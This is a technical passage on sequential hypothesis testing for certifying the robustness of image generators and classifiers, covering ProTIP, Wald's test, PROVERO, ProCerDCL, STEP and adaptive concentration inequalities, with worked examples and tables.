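Beta spending also makes the harmless verdict more precise. *Sequential Analysis* points out that controlling the Type II error of the ordinary test amounts to controlling the Type I error of a test for rejecting the named effect. ProTIP's harmless verdict thus works like the non-inferiority test with a margin of half a standard deviation, but with a 30% error probability. A fixed test would need about 175 pictures to cut this to 5% while keeping the Type I error at 5%, compared with about 77 at ProTIP's error rates.

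A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. A binding rule requires the researcher to stop whenever the statistic drops to the lower boundary. Some tests that would have ended in a false positive then stop for futility first, so the efficacy boundaries can be slightly lower. But if the researcher continues anyway, the Type I error exceeds α. With a non-binding rule, the efficacy boundaries are calculated as if there were no futility stopping, so the Type I error stays within α even if the researcher continues. *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* (2017) notes that such a rule can still reduce power, which requires a larger sample to compensate.

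Non-binding futility rules suit clinical trials, where a committee may have good reasons to continue after the futility boundary is crossed. ProTIP also uses a non-binding rule, although a program can always stop when the rule requires it. As a result, its Type I error is a little lower than necessary. When the pictures have not changed, the total probability of stopping for efficacy at one of the first four looks is 4.1%, and the last look adds at most 0.7 percentage points. A binding rule would use the remaining allowed error and need slightly fewer pictures.

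### ProTIP's five looks

Zhang and colleagues computed the design with rpact, a package for planning clinical trials. The picture counts in the table cover both prompts. They are not whole numbers because the package does not round. The published code uses 12 pictures per prompt at each look, for a maximum of 120. The last two columns give the probability that the test ends at each look, with either verdict, first for a typo with no effect and then for one that lowers the score by half a standard deviation.

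| Look | Pictures so far | Harmless if Z is at most | Adversarial if Z is at least | Ends here, no change | Ends here, fall of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6 | −0.145 | 2.176 | 45.7% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 47.2 | 0.511 | 2.144 | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 70.9 | 1.027 | 2.113 | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 94.5 | 1.497 | 2.090 | 6.9% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 118.1 | 2.071 | 2.071 | 2.4% | 9.5% |

The harmless boundary rises steeply. At the first look, the test stops for futility only if the pictures from the misspelt prompt score slightly better than the originals. By the fourth, it stops even if the average score has fallen by up to 0.31 standard deviations, because only one batch remains to make the fall significant.

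Zhang and colleagues describe the efficacy rule as comparing the p-value at each look with the cumulative Type I error spent by then. Implementing the rule this way would raise the total error rate from the intended 5% to roughly 9% if no test stopped for futility, because the last look alone would use the full 5% after earlier looks had already spent most of it. Their appendix gives the correct levels for the p-value, which are 0.0148, 0.0160, 0.0173, 0.0183 and 0.0192.

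### One typo, two outcomes

Suppose a typo turns "white" into "whote", and the CLIP scores have a known standard deviation of 2 points. After 12 pictures from each prompt, the misspelt prompt's scores average 1.1 points lower. The standard error is 2 · √(2/12) = 0.816, so Z is 1.1/0.816, or 1.35. This lies between the boundaries, so the test continues. The table shows two ways it might go on.

| Look | Continue if Z is between | Average fall, case A | Z, case A | Average fall, case B | Z, case B |
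|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.145 and 2.176 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.511 and 2.144 | 1.05 | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.027 and 2.113 | 1.10 | 2.33 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

In case A the later batches confirm the fall. Z passes the upper boundary at the third look, and ProTIP labels the typo adversarial. In case B the second and third batches score slightly higher than the originals. The average fall shrinks to 0.3 points, Z drops below the lower boundary, and ProTIP labels the typo harmless. Both cases use 72 pictures.

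Case A also shows that looking more than once raises the threshold for significance. At the second look, Z is 1.82, which would have been significant in a test planned for exactly 24 pictures per prompt. The sequential test requires 2.144, so sampling continues. Likewise, a typo that reaches the fifth look with a Z of 1.9 counts as harmless, though it would count as adversarial in a single test on the same pictures.

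### How much early stopping saves

Zhang and colleagues tested 400 perturbations of one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each changing a tenth of the words. ProTIP labelled 347 harmless, 246 of them at the first look. It reached 97% of the harmless verdicts and 68% of the adversarial ones before the last look. The reduction in images generated is smaller than these percentages, since a test that stops at the fourth look skips only one batch in five.

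A surprisingly high share of the tests, 62%, stopped for futility at the first look. If none of the 400 typos had any effect, only 44% should have stopped there, and harmful typos would lower that figure. Pictures from the misspelt prompts must therefore have scored better, on the whole, than the originals they were compared with. Some typos may really raise the score. But the same pattern would appear if every test reused one set of original pictures and the first batch of that set happened to score low, which would push all 400 tests towards the harmless verdict.

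This prompt is also unusual. Zhang and colleagues report averages over 36 prompts. With the same model and typo rate, an average of only 121 perturbations per prompt stopped for futility at the first look, with a standard deviation of 70. In the table below, each pair of numbers gives the average number of adversarial verdicts, then harmless ones. The last column is calculated from these counts, assuming 400 perturbations per prompt and 23.6 pictures per look.

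| Model, share of words changed | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Pictures per perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 10% | 47, 121 | 22, 82 | 20, 43 | 14, 20 | 51 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20% | 83, 99 | 38, 54 | 23, 34 | 19, 19 | 50 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 10% | 48, 100 | 25, 86 | 19, 45 | 16, 23 | 54 |
| SDXL Turbo, 10% | 64, 136 | 21, 73 | 15, 34 | 12, 19 | 47 |

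With more typos, harmful effects become more common, so more tests stop early for efficacy and fewer for futility. The average sample size barely changes, which is an advantage of having both boundaries.

Zhang and colleagues compare these picture counts with the 118 pictures needed for all five looks. By that standard, a stop at the first look saves four fifths of the pictures, and the averages in the table are 55% to 61% lower. But a single test would need fewer than 118 pictures, because the five-look design needs a larger maximum to compensate for its early looks. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) explains that the standard procedure takes the sample size of a fixed test and inflates it. ProTIP's inflation factor is 1.5405, so a fixed test with the same error rates needs 118.1/1.5405, or about 77 pictures.

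| True fall in the score | Expected pictures | Saving over 118 | Saving over 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 62% | 41% |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 60 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 61 | 48% | 21% |

Averaged over 36 prompts, the sequential test needs 30% to 39% fewer labels than the fixed test. This saving is worthwhile when one certificate needs a hundred labels, but it is well short of the fourfold saving that the first-look figures suggest. A perturbation that reaches the fifth look needs 54% more labels than it would under the fixed test.

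A tester can save about as many pictures by sharing one large set of originals as by stopping early. All 400 perturbations share one original prompt, so the tester could generate 1,000 pictures from it once and compare the pictures from every misspelt prompt with them. This removes nearly all the noise from one side of the comparison. A fixed test with the same error rates then needs about 20 pictures from each misspelt prompt, plus 2.5 per perturbation for the shared set. ProTIP's design would use an average of 23 to 30 pictures from each misspelt prompt, even if it reused its originals. Chance variation in the shared set matters much less with 1,000 pictures than with 12, because the standard error of the mean is only 0.03 standard deviations. Adding early stopping would reduce the number of pictures further.

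### Twelve pictures per group

Group sequential boundaries rely on a normal approximation. According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), the usual assumption is that the statistics at all looks have a joint normal distribution with known correlations. Pocock (1977) derived exact results for normal data with a known variance, and simulations in that article indicated that they could be adapted to other kinds of data. Someone testing an image generator, however, has to estimate the variance, at first from only 24 pictures.

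The test statistic then follows a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. If the tester compared the first t-statistic with 2.176, the chance of a false positive at the first look would be about 2.0% instead of 1.5%. Comparing the p-value of the t-test with the level for that look, 0.0148, corrects this by raising the threshold to about 2.33. The appendix by Zhang and colleagues makes this correction, which puts the efficacy boundary at an observed fall of 0.959 standard deviations instead of the 0.895 given by the normal approximation. If the scores are normally distributed, the test at the first look is then exact. Later looks remain approximate because successive t-statistics are not jointly normal, but the error shrinks as pictures accumulate.

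An adversarial label at the first look requires an observed fall of at least 0.959, nearly twice the fall the test is designed to detect, so a typo with a true effect of 0.5 gets the label then only when chance exaggerates its effect. *Sequential Analysis* warns of this bias in every study that stops early for efficacy. The labels keep their error rates, but a simple average of the falls observed at stopping is a biased estimate of how much typos lower the score.

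CLIP scores may not be normally distributed either. If a generator sometimes leaves out the dog, a few scores will be much lower than the rest. Under the null hypothesis, both groups have the same distribution and the same size, so the skewness cancels in the difference between their means, which reduces the problem. A tester who prefers not to rely on this can use a permutation test, which shuffles the pictures between the two groups many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) combines such a test with the same spending functions.

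The approximation matters least for the most common verdict, that a typo is not adversarial. The first futility boundary is close to zero, where the t and normal distributions almost coincide, so a typo with no effect has about a 44% chance of being cleared at the first look under either distribution. The t distribution's heavier tails mainly affect adversarial verdicts, where a false positive is safer than a false negative.

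## Sequential tests of a threshold: Wald's test, the indifference zone and three-valued verdicts

Each label from the inner test is a yes/no observation, and the outer test uses a stream of them to decide whether R reaches the target b. In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test for such data, the sequential probability ratio test. It can stop after any observation and often needs only about half as many as a test with a fixed sample size. However, the tester has to choose two values of R, and the error guarantees do not cover the values between them, which is a weakness for certification. We assume for now that every label is correct.

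### The likelihood ratio and its two boundaries

Call the two values r₀ and r₁, with r₀ the lower. After h harmless and a adversarial draws, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [ r₁^h · (1 − r₁)^a ] / [ r₀^h · (1 − r₀)^a ].

The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the observed draws if R = r₁, divided by their probability if R = r₀. The tester accepts r₁ once Λ reaches an upper boundary A, accepts r₀ once Λ drops to a lower boundary B, and otherwise draws again.

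The error bound follows from the definition of Λ. Any sequence of draws that ends at the upper boundary is at least A times as probable under r₁ as under r₀. Adding up all such sequences gives

Pr(accept r₁ if R = r₁) ≥ A · Pr(accept r₁ if R = r₀).

The left side is 1 − β and the probability on the right is α, so α ≤ (1 − β)/A. The same argument at the lower boundary gives β ≤ B · (1 − α). Wald therefore set

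A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

These choices are approximate because Λ moves in jumps and usually lands slightly beyond a boundary. With both target error rates set to 5%, A is 19, and the inequalities allow either true error rate to be as high as 5.3%, although the two can't add up to more than 10%. A tester who needs a strict 5% limit on false certificates can use A = 1/α = 20, which adds fewer than two draws on average in the example below.

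Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with errors as small at r₀ and r₁ has a lower average sample size at either value. A single run can still need more samples than a fixed-sample test would, and the result does not extend to values of R between r₀ and r₁.

### 0.85 against 0.75

Take r₁ = 0.85, r₀ = 0.75 and 5% for both errors. It is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the ratio into a running total. Each harmless draw adds ln(0.85/0.75) = 0.125, and each adversarial draw subtracts ln(0.25/0.15) = 0.511, so one adversarial draw cancels about four harmless ones. The total starts at 0, and the test stops when it reaches ln 19 = 2.944 or −2.944. In terms of counts, the rule is:

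| Draws | Accept 0.85 if adversarial draws are at most | Accept 0.75 if they are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 | 15 | 25 |
| 200 | 34 | 44 |

The average sample size comes from Wald's identity, by which the average final total equals the average number of draws times the average step.

- If R = 0.85, the average step is 0.85 · 0.125 − 0.15 · 0.511 = 0.0298. The total ends at 2.944 in 95% of runs and at −2.944 in 5%, so its average is 0.9 · 2.944 = 2.650. The test needs about 2.650/0.0298 = 89 draws.
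- If R = 0.75, the average step is 0.75 · 0.125 − 0.25 · 0.511 = −0.0338, and the test needs about 2.650/0.0338 = 78 draws.

The true averages are slightly higher because the calculation ignores the jump past the boundary. A fixed sample with the same errors needs, by the normal approximation,

n = [ 1.645 · (√(0.75 · 0.25) + √(0.85 · 0.15)) / 0.10 ]² ≈ 169.

Wald's test thus saves about half the draws. ProTIP's test saved less, between 21% and 41% of the pictures, partly because it could stop at only five points.

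### When R lies between the two values

Suppose R is just below 0.80. The average step is then −0.002, so the total drifts almost at random until it reaches a boundary. The test takes about 134 draws on average and accepts 0.85 in about 45% of runs. If the tester reads that verdict as "R is at least 0.8", they will falsely certify nearly half of all models just below the target, even though the test meets its 5% error rates at 0.75 and 0.85.

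The average sample size also peaks between the two values. With error rates of 5%, the peak is about 136 draws, below the 169 that a fixed sample needs. With error rates of 0.1%, it is about 746, while a fixed sample needs only 596. No number of draws is certain to be enough, so a tester with a limited budget needs a rule for what to do when it runs out.

Statistical model checking, which verifies systems by simulating them many times, accepts this behaviour and makes it part of the specification. In 2002 Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, used Wald's test to decide whether a simulated system has some property with at least a required probability. They placed an indifference region around the threshold. In the notation used here, it runs from b − d to b + d. The test compares "R is at least b + d" with "R is at most b −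 d", and if R lies in between, either verdict counts as correct. The model checker PRISM has the same test, with d as a setting. (The stopping conditions printed in the 2002 paper assign the two verdicts to the wrong boundaries, so anyone who programs the test from it should swap them.)

An indifference zone around the target suits a user who doesn't mind whether the true value is 0.79 or 0.81. But a certificate is a claim that R is at least b, so the zone should lie entirely above the target. The tester sets r₀ = 0.80, and because the chance of passing rises with R, it stays within the 5% limit for every R up to 0.80. The table compares four zones, with the limits for both errors set at 5%.

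| Zone | Average draws at lower end | Average draws at upper end | Fixed sample | Chance of passing at R = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 78 | 89 | 169 | 45% |
| 0.775 to 0.825 | 328 | 349 | 688 | 48% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 60 | 72 | 133 | 5% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 293 | 316 | 620 | 5% |

Halving the width of the indifference zone takes roughly four times as many draws. Moving the zone above the target adds no draws in this example and means that a model with R = 0.79 is rarely certified, but a model with R = 0.82 will often fail.

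### Early uses with adversarial examples

By 2018, researchers were applying Wald's test to adversarial examples. They used it to repair or flag individual inputs, not to certify anything about R.

In *SATYA*, Raj, Pullum and colleagues tried to recover the correct label of an image that an attacker might have altered. Their method takes the classifier's two most likely labels and moves the image to the border between them. It then draws random images around that point and tests whether the classifier gives the second label more than 53% or less than 47% of the time. With the error probability set to one in a million, Wald's test stops when one label leads by 115 votes. On 50,000 altered images per classifier, the method recovered the correct label for 95.76% with CaffeNet and 97.43% with GoogLeNet.

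The one-in-a-million error rate does not always hold, because sampling stops at 2,000 draws. If the true share is 53%, Wald's test needs about 1,900 draws on average, so many runs reach the limit and are decided by a simple majority, which is wrong about 0.4% of the time at that share. The method also relies on the correct label being in second place. This is usually true for DeepFool, the attack used in the experiment, because it stops as soon as the label changes, but it might not be true for an attack that continued past that point.

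Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, kept the input fixed and made small random changes to the network. The network's label changed much more often for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. In one setting with handwritten digits, the label changed for 3.9% of altered networks on ordinary images and for 28% to 59% on adversarial images from five attacks. Their detector generates altered networks one at a time and uses Wald's test to decide whether the rate of label changes exceeds a threshold.

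With the best kind of alteration, the test detected 96.4% of adversarial digits using 74 altered networks on average, and 90.6% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images using 86. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary digits and 26% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, even though both error levels were 5%. Those levels limit only the errors in judging whether an image's rate of label changes is above the threshold. Some ordinary images do have a rate above it, so drawing more networks would not stop the test from flagging them.

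### PROVERO's family of intervals

Wald's test can be inefficient when R is far from the indifference zone. Suppose 30% of perturbations are adversarial and the tester wants to decide, with 1% error rates, whether the share is at most 0.1 or above 0.101. A Wald test of 0.1 against 0.101 needs about 2,080 draws, because each draw gives little evidence for one value over the other. A test of 0.101 against 0.3 would need only about 30, but the tester doesn't know beforehand that the share is 0.3.

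*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with PROVERO, a tool that tries easy comparisons before hard ones. It works with the adversarial share p = 1 − R and takes a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error level δ. It answers yes if p ≤ θ and no if p > θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. Between θ and θ + η it may answer either way, so this band is an indifference zone. A yes therefore supports only the claim that p is at most θ + η. To certify R ≥ 0.8, the tester has to set θ + η = 0.2, for example with θ = 0.15 and η = 0.05.

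PROVERO runs a series of fixed-sample tests, each on an interval (θ₁, θ₂), and gives each test

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ′)

fresh draws. This number comes from Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sample share can stray from the true share. Wide intervals need few draws, so PROVERO starts with the widest one on each side of the band and halves them until their width is down to η. An interval below θ can produce only an early yes, and one above θ + η only an early no. If none of them settles the matter, a last test on the band itself decides. To keep the total error within δ, PROVERO divides δ by the largest possible number of tests and uses the result as δ′.

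With θ = 0.15, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the series is as follows.

| Interval for the adversarial share | Draws | Possible early verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 69 | Yes |
| 0.20 to 1 | 39 | No |
| 0.075 to 0.15 | 956 | Yes |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 113 | No |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 359 | No |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1,235 | No |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 3,497 | Either (final test) |

The first test returns yes only if all 69 draws are harmless. A model with R = 0.95 usually fails this test and passes the third, after 1,064 draws in total. Wald's test with an indifference zone from 0.80 to 0.85 gives nearly the same guarantee and would need about 68 draws. Most of the difference comes from the Chernoff bounds, which are much looser than an exact calculation, and from the unsuccessful tests before the third. However, PROVERO has a fixed maximum, here 6,268 draws, which the plain Wald test lacks.

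Baluta and colleagues compare PROVERO with estimating p to within η/2, whatever the value of p. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3, estimation takes over 55 million draws and PROVERO takes 4,246. Nearly all of this saving comes from measuring p only as precisely as the question requires. Wald's test also makes this saving, taking about 2,080 draws.

Experiments with PROVERO measured the largest perturbation size at which it still certified an adversarial share of about one in a thousand. They compared this with the smallest perturbation that PGD, a standard attack, needed to fool the network. Across images, the two sizes had a correlation of 0.96 for one six-layer network and 0.69 for another, so the certified size is a useful way to rank inputs.

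### A third verdict

PROVERO's answer may be literally false when the true probability lies inside its band. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by allowing the verifier to give no verdict. It tests compilers that turn a trained model into faster code. This code may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally the predicted label. A draw is a violation if the original and compiled models give different labels for the same perturbed input, and p is the probability of a violation.

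ProCerDCL has three possible outcomes:

- Accept asserts that p ≤ θ.
- Reject asserts that p > θ + η.
- No verdict means that the evidence supports neither assertion.

False acceptance and false rejection each have probability at most δ. Suppose θ = 0.20, η = 0.05 and the true p is 0.22. Accepting would be wrong because p is above 0.20, and rejecting would be wrong because p is not above θ + η = 0.25. The correct outcome for any p inside this band is therefore no verdict. PROVERO's guarantee would have allowed either answer.

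When the test is applied to R, acceptance with θ = 0.20 means R ≥ 0.80, so the tester no longer has to move the threshold to get the intended certificate. The tolerance η makes rejection a stronger claim and determines when the test stops without a decision, but it does not affect what acceptance means.

The procedure grows a single sample and, at planned checkpoints, computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact binomial confidence interval for p. It accepts if the upper end is at most θ, rejects if the lower end is above θ + η, and otherwise continues. To set the sampling cap, it uses PROVERO's formula for the band, with the full δ in place of δ′, and rounds the result up to a whole number of batches. If the cap allows T checkpoints, each interval is built to miss p with probability at most δ/T. The chance that any of them misses is then at most δ, even if the checkpoints are dependent.

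For θ = 0.20, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,631 draws. Batches of 100 give 27 checkpoints, each with an error probability of 0.185%, split equally between the two ends of the interval. After the first 100 draws, ProCerDCL accepts if at most 8 are adversarial and rejects if at least 40 are. With a single planned look at 100 draws, the acceptance limit would be 13. After 200 draws, ProCerDCL accepts if at most 22 are adversarial. A model with R = 0.9 passes at the first checkpoint about 32% of the time and has more chances to pass later.

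More frequent checkpoints make each interval wider. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used θ = 0.01, η = 0.005 and δ = 0.01 and checked after every draw, up to 22,105 times. With these settings, acceptance takes 1,523 draws even if none is a violation, compared with 459 for a single planned one-sided test. A second version of ProCerDCL replaces the corrected intervals with a confidence sequence, whose intervals are valid at every sample size without dividing the error in this way.

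### Samples and verdicts

The ProCerDCL experiments use PROVERO as the baseline, which the reference list cites in its 2021 conference version. Both methods searched for the largest perturbation size at which a single compiled model kept its label with high enough probability. Each search ran the verifier at many sizes. The table gives the average number of draws per search, in thousands, over 50 images in each of four settings.

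| Network and data | PROVERO | ProCerDCL, corrected exact intervals | ProCerDCL, confidence sequence | ProCerDCL, forced to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 375.0 | 102.3 | 90.7 | 155.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 348.7 | 96.0 | 82.6 | 138.9 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 473.0 | 131.5 | 118.9 | 200.5 |
| ResNet-34, SVHN | 508.5 | 142.5 | 130.3 | 210.6 |

PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as the two versions of ProCerDCL that may withhold a verdict. Li and colleagues describe PROVERO's guarantee as weaker, and its answers do mean less. But PROVERO must always answer, while ProCerDCL can stop at the cap without a decision. The last column gives the fairer measure of the statistical improvement because it makes ProCerDCL decide under PROVERO's rules. There, the ratio drops to between 2.4 and 2.5.

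Tests that ended without a verdict used 61% of ProCerDCL's draws because they ran to the cap. The 1% error applies to each test, not to a whole search. A search may run 22 to 32 tests, so the guaranteed confidence in its result is only 68% to 78%. Dividing the 1% among the tests restores 99% confidence for the search but needs about 1.5 times as many draws.

To check the guarantee, Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests at each of 12 known values of p. The 10,000 runs outside the band produced no wrong verdicts, and the 2,000 runs inside it produced one, a rejection at the upper edge. ProCerDCL reached the correct decision in every run with p at most half of θ or at least twice θ + η.

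The 840 checks of agreement between original and compiled models covered 21 combinations of model and dataset, with 20 images each and two compilers. At a threshold of 0.001, they produced 817 acceptances, 19 cases without a verdict and 4 rejections. The median check took 13,312 draws, each of which required running both models. An acceptance covers only random perturbations of one size applied to one image, so the 817 acceptances do not show that the compilers are correct. The 1% error also does not cover all 840 checks together.

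ProCerDCL's verdicts are local to each test image, as two known compiler bugs show. The first bug replaced a smooth interpolation step with a cruder one. ProCerDCL rejected the faulty build on all 30 test images, after a median of about 1,000 draws, and accepted the repaired build on all 30. The second bug, in the attention layers of a vision model, changed 19% of predictions on unperturbed test images. ProCerDCL rejected that build on 21 of 30 images, gave no verdict on 6, and accepted it on 3 because the bug did not affect predictions near them.

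### When each trial is physical

Early stopping matters most when each trial needs a person as well as a computer. To compare two robot control programs, or policies, someone has to run each one and put the objects back after every trial, so researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sequential test called STEP for these comparisons. Its null hypothesis is that the new policy succeeds no more often than the old one.

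STEP can't compare two fixed values as Wald's test does, because neither success rate is known. Its Type I error has to stay within the limit for every pair of equal success rates. Given a maximum number of trials, STEP lets the Type I error accumulate evenly up to that point. For each number of trials, an optimisation program finds the largest set of results that can justify stopping within that allowance. The program computes these sets before the first trial, so the researcher only has to look up each result during testing. The two-sided version can favour either policy or end undecided, so it also has three outcomes.

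Snyder and colleagues applied the test to records of completed experiments to see when it would have stopped. Trial counts are per policy or condition, and the error level is 5%.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials recorded | STEP stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 21 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar towel | 40% and 82% | 50 | 14 |
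| Carrot on a plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The first two results use a maximum of 200 trials. Raising the maximum to 500 delays the decisions only to 23 and 18 trials, so the researcher can allow for a difficult comparison without adding many trials to an easy one. A competing sequential test based on betting methods stopped one trial sooner than STEP in both cases. STEP's advantage of up to 40% fewer trials appears in harder comparisons. In a simulated task with success rates of 0% and 3%, for example, STEP needed 199 trials, and the two competing tests needed 329 and 403.

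In the carrot experiments, neither STEP nor the competing methods had reached a decision after 100 trials. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming gaps of eight or nine percentage points would require a budget of about 500 trials.

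## Adaptive concentration inequalities

Wald's test needs few draws, but the tester has to choose two values of R beforehand, and the error guarantees do not apply to values between them. An adaptive concentration inequality avoids both limitations. It gives an interval around the observed share of harmless draws that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains R at every sample size simultaneously. The tester can therefore recompute the interval after each draw and stop when its lower end reaches the target. The interval is wider than Hoeffding's, and the difference is large at a few hundred draws. As before, we assume that every label is correct.

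### One boundary for every stopping rule

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, derive such an inequality by treating the results as a random walk. The walk goes up by 1 − R after a harmless draw and down by R after an adversarial one, so its average step is zero. After n draws its height is

S_n = n · (R̂ − R),

where R̂ is the share of harmless draws so far. When the walk is high, the sample makes the model look more robust than it is.

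Let f(n) be a boundary that depends on the number of draws. The following two statements are equivalent:

- For every stopping time J, Pr(S_J ≥ f(J)) ≤ δ.
- Pr(S_n ≥ f(n) for at least one n) ≤ δ.

The second statement implies the first because a walk that never reaches the boundary is below it whenever the tester stops. For the converse, suppose the tester stops the first time the walk reaches the boundary. Then S_J ≥ f(J) happens exactly when the walk ever reaches the boundary, so the first statement becomes the second. This stopping rule is the worst case, so a boundary that holds for it also holds for any other rule, such as stopping when the money runs out.

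### The law of the iterated logarithm

Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to the boundary √(n · ln(1/δ)/2), which is a constant times √n. Every boundary of this order fails because the walk S_n eventually crosses it. The standard deviation of S_n is σ√n, with σ² = R(1 − R), so the probability that S_n is above C√n converges to a positive value as n grows. If the tester looks after 100 draws, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on, nearly all the draws at each look are new. The looks are therefore almost independent, and the walk is certain to be above C√n at one of them eventually. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that the walk crosses a boundary with probability 1 if the boundary falls below some constant multiple of √n infinitely often.

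The law of the iterated logarithm, which Khinchin and Kolmogorov established in the 1920s, gives the exact height of the largest deviations:

lim sup S_n / (σ · √(2n · ln ln n)) = 1, with probability 1.

The walk rises above 0.99 times the curve σ√(2n · ln ln n) infinitely often, but above 1.01 times the curve only a finite number of times. The factor √(2 · ln ln n) is the curve's height in standard deviations of the walk, and it grows very slowly, from 1.75 after 100 draws to 2.29 after a million and 2.58 after a trillion. A boundary therefore has to grow only a little faster than √n. But the law describes only what happens as n goes to infinity, and a tester with a few hundred draws needs to know the chance of a crossing from the first draw on.

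### A proof by growing blocks

The simplest way to get a bound that holds at every n simultaneously is to allow a failure probability of δ/(2n²) at draw n. These probabilities sum to 0.82δ over all n, and applying Hoeffding's inequality at each n gives the boundary √(n · ln(2n²/δ)/2). This boundary contains ln n where the law of the iterated logarithm has ln ln n. It is wider because the method adds the failure probabilities as if failures at different draws never overlapped, although successive sums are highly correlated (0.995 for S₁₀₀ and S₁₀₁).

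Grouping the draws into blocks of growing length avoids this. Choose a number c greater than 1, and let block k contain every n from c^k up to, but not including, c^(k+1), starting with k = 0. Within a block, one bound covers all the looks. For any r > 0, the quantity exp(r·S_n − r²n/8) starts at 1 and does not grow on average, because each step of the walk takes one of two values that are 1 apart. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches a level K is at most 1/K. Setting r = 4h/m then gives

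Pr(S_n ≥ h for some n ≤ m) ≤ exp(−2h²/m).

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same figure for the single time m, so the looks before m cost nothing extra.

Now take the boundary

f(n) = √( n · (a · ln(log_c n + 1) + b) ).

Throughout block k it is at least as high as at the start of the block, where f² = c^k · (a · ln(k + 1) + b), and the block ends before c^(k+1). The chance of a crossing in block k is therefore at most

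exp( −(2/c) · (a · ln(k + 1) + b) ) = (k + 1)^(−2a/c) · e^(−2b/c).

It remains to add up the blocks. The sum 1 + 2^(−s) + 3^(−s) + … is finite when s is greater than 1, and its value is the Riemann zeta function ζ(s). So if a > c/2,

Pr(S_n ≥ f(n) for some n) ≤ ζ(2a/c) · e^(−2b/c),

which is the bound in the theorem of Zhao and colleagues. The double logarithm appears because the boundary only has to grow with the logarithm of the block number, and the block number is itself about log_c n. With c = 1.1, going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the number of looks a hundredfold but the number of blocks only from 49 to 97.

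### The half-width and its constants

Zhao and colleagues recommend a = 0.6 and c = 1.1, which after rounding give a crossing probability of at most 12 · e^(−1.8b). An interval also has to guard against a low walk, which doubles this to 24 · e^(−1.8b). Setting the result equal to δ, solving for b and dividing f(n) by n gives the half-width

ε(n) = √( (0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n ).

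With probability at least 1 − δ, R̂ is within ε(n) of R at every n.

Zhao and colleagues remark that a and c hardly affect the quality of the bound. One reviewer in the paper's published NIPS reviews (2016) asked what this meant and what would happen if c were, say, 20. With δ = 0.05 and a kept proportional to c, the half-width after 100 draws is 0.24 for c = 1.1, 0.26 for c = 1.5 and 0.85 for c = 20. The remark therefore holds only near the recommended values. The proof treats every draw count in a block as though sampling had reached the block's end, so the bound loosens when a large c makes the blocks long.

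Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 unbiased walks and compared them with the one-sided boundaries for δ = 0.05. About 25% crossed Hoeffding's boundary before step 100,000, and none crossed the adaptive boundary. A fair-coin walk has only about a 0.7% chance of being above Hoeffding's boundary at any single late step, so nearly all of the 25% came from checking repeatedly.

No walk crossed the adaptive boundary, which also means that its true error rate was far below 5%. Part of the gap comes from the sum over blocks, whose terms shrink so slowly that half of the error allowance goes to sample sizes above 10⁴⁸, which no tester will ever reach. A tester could narrow the boundary only so far, though. When Zhao and colleagues halved it, their test ran about four times as fast, but its accuracy fell below the required 95%.

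They also report that their bound is tighter than three earlier ones, including the simple bound with ln n, by a factor of roughly 1.5. Calculating the one-sided bounds with δ = 0.05 gives that factor against the simple bound at 100,000 draws. At 100 draws the adaptive bound is only 9% narrower, and below 29 draws it is wider. The double logarithm therefore helps a lot in long runs but only a little in runs of a practical length for testing image generators. Later bounds are tighter, including one by Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) for bounded data.

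### The 80% target

The table shows the half-width for the running example, with b = 0.8 and δ = 0.05. The last two columns give Hoeffding's two-sided bound for a tester who chose that number of draws beforehand.

| Draws | Adaptive half-width | Harmless draws needed | Fixed-sample half-width | Harmless draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.240 | Cannot pass | 0.136 | 94 |
| 146 | 0.200 | 146 | 0.112 | 134 |
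| 200 | 0.171 | 195 | 0.096 | 180 |
| 400 | 0.122 | 369 | 0.068 | 348 |
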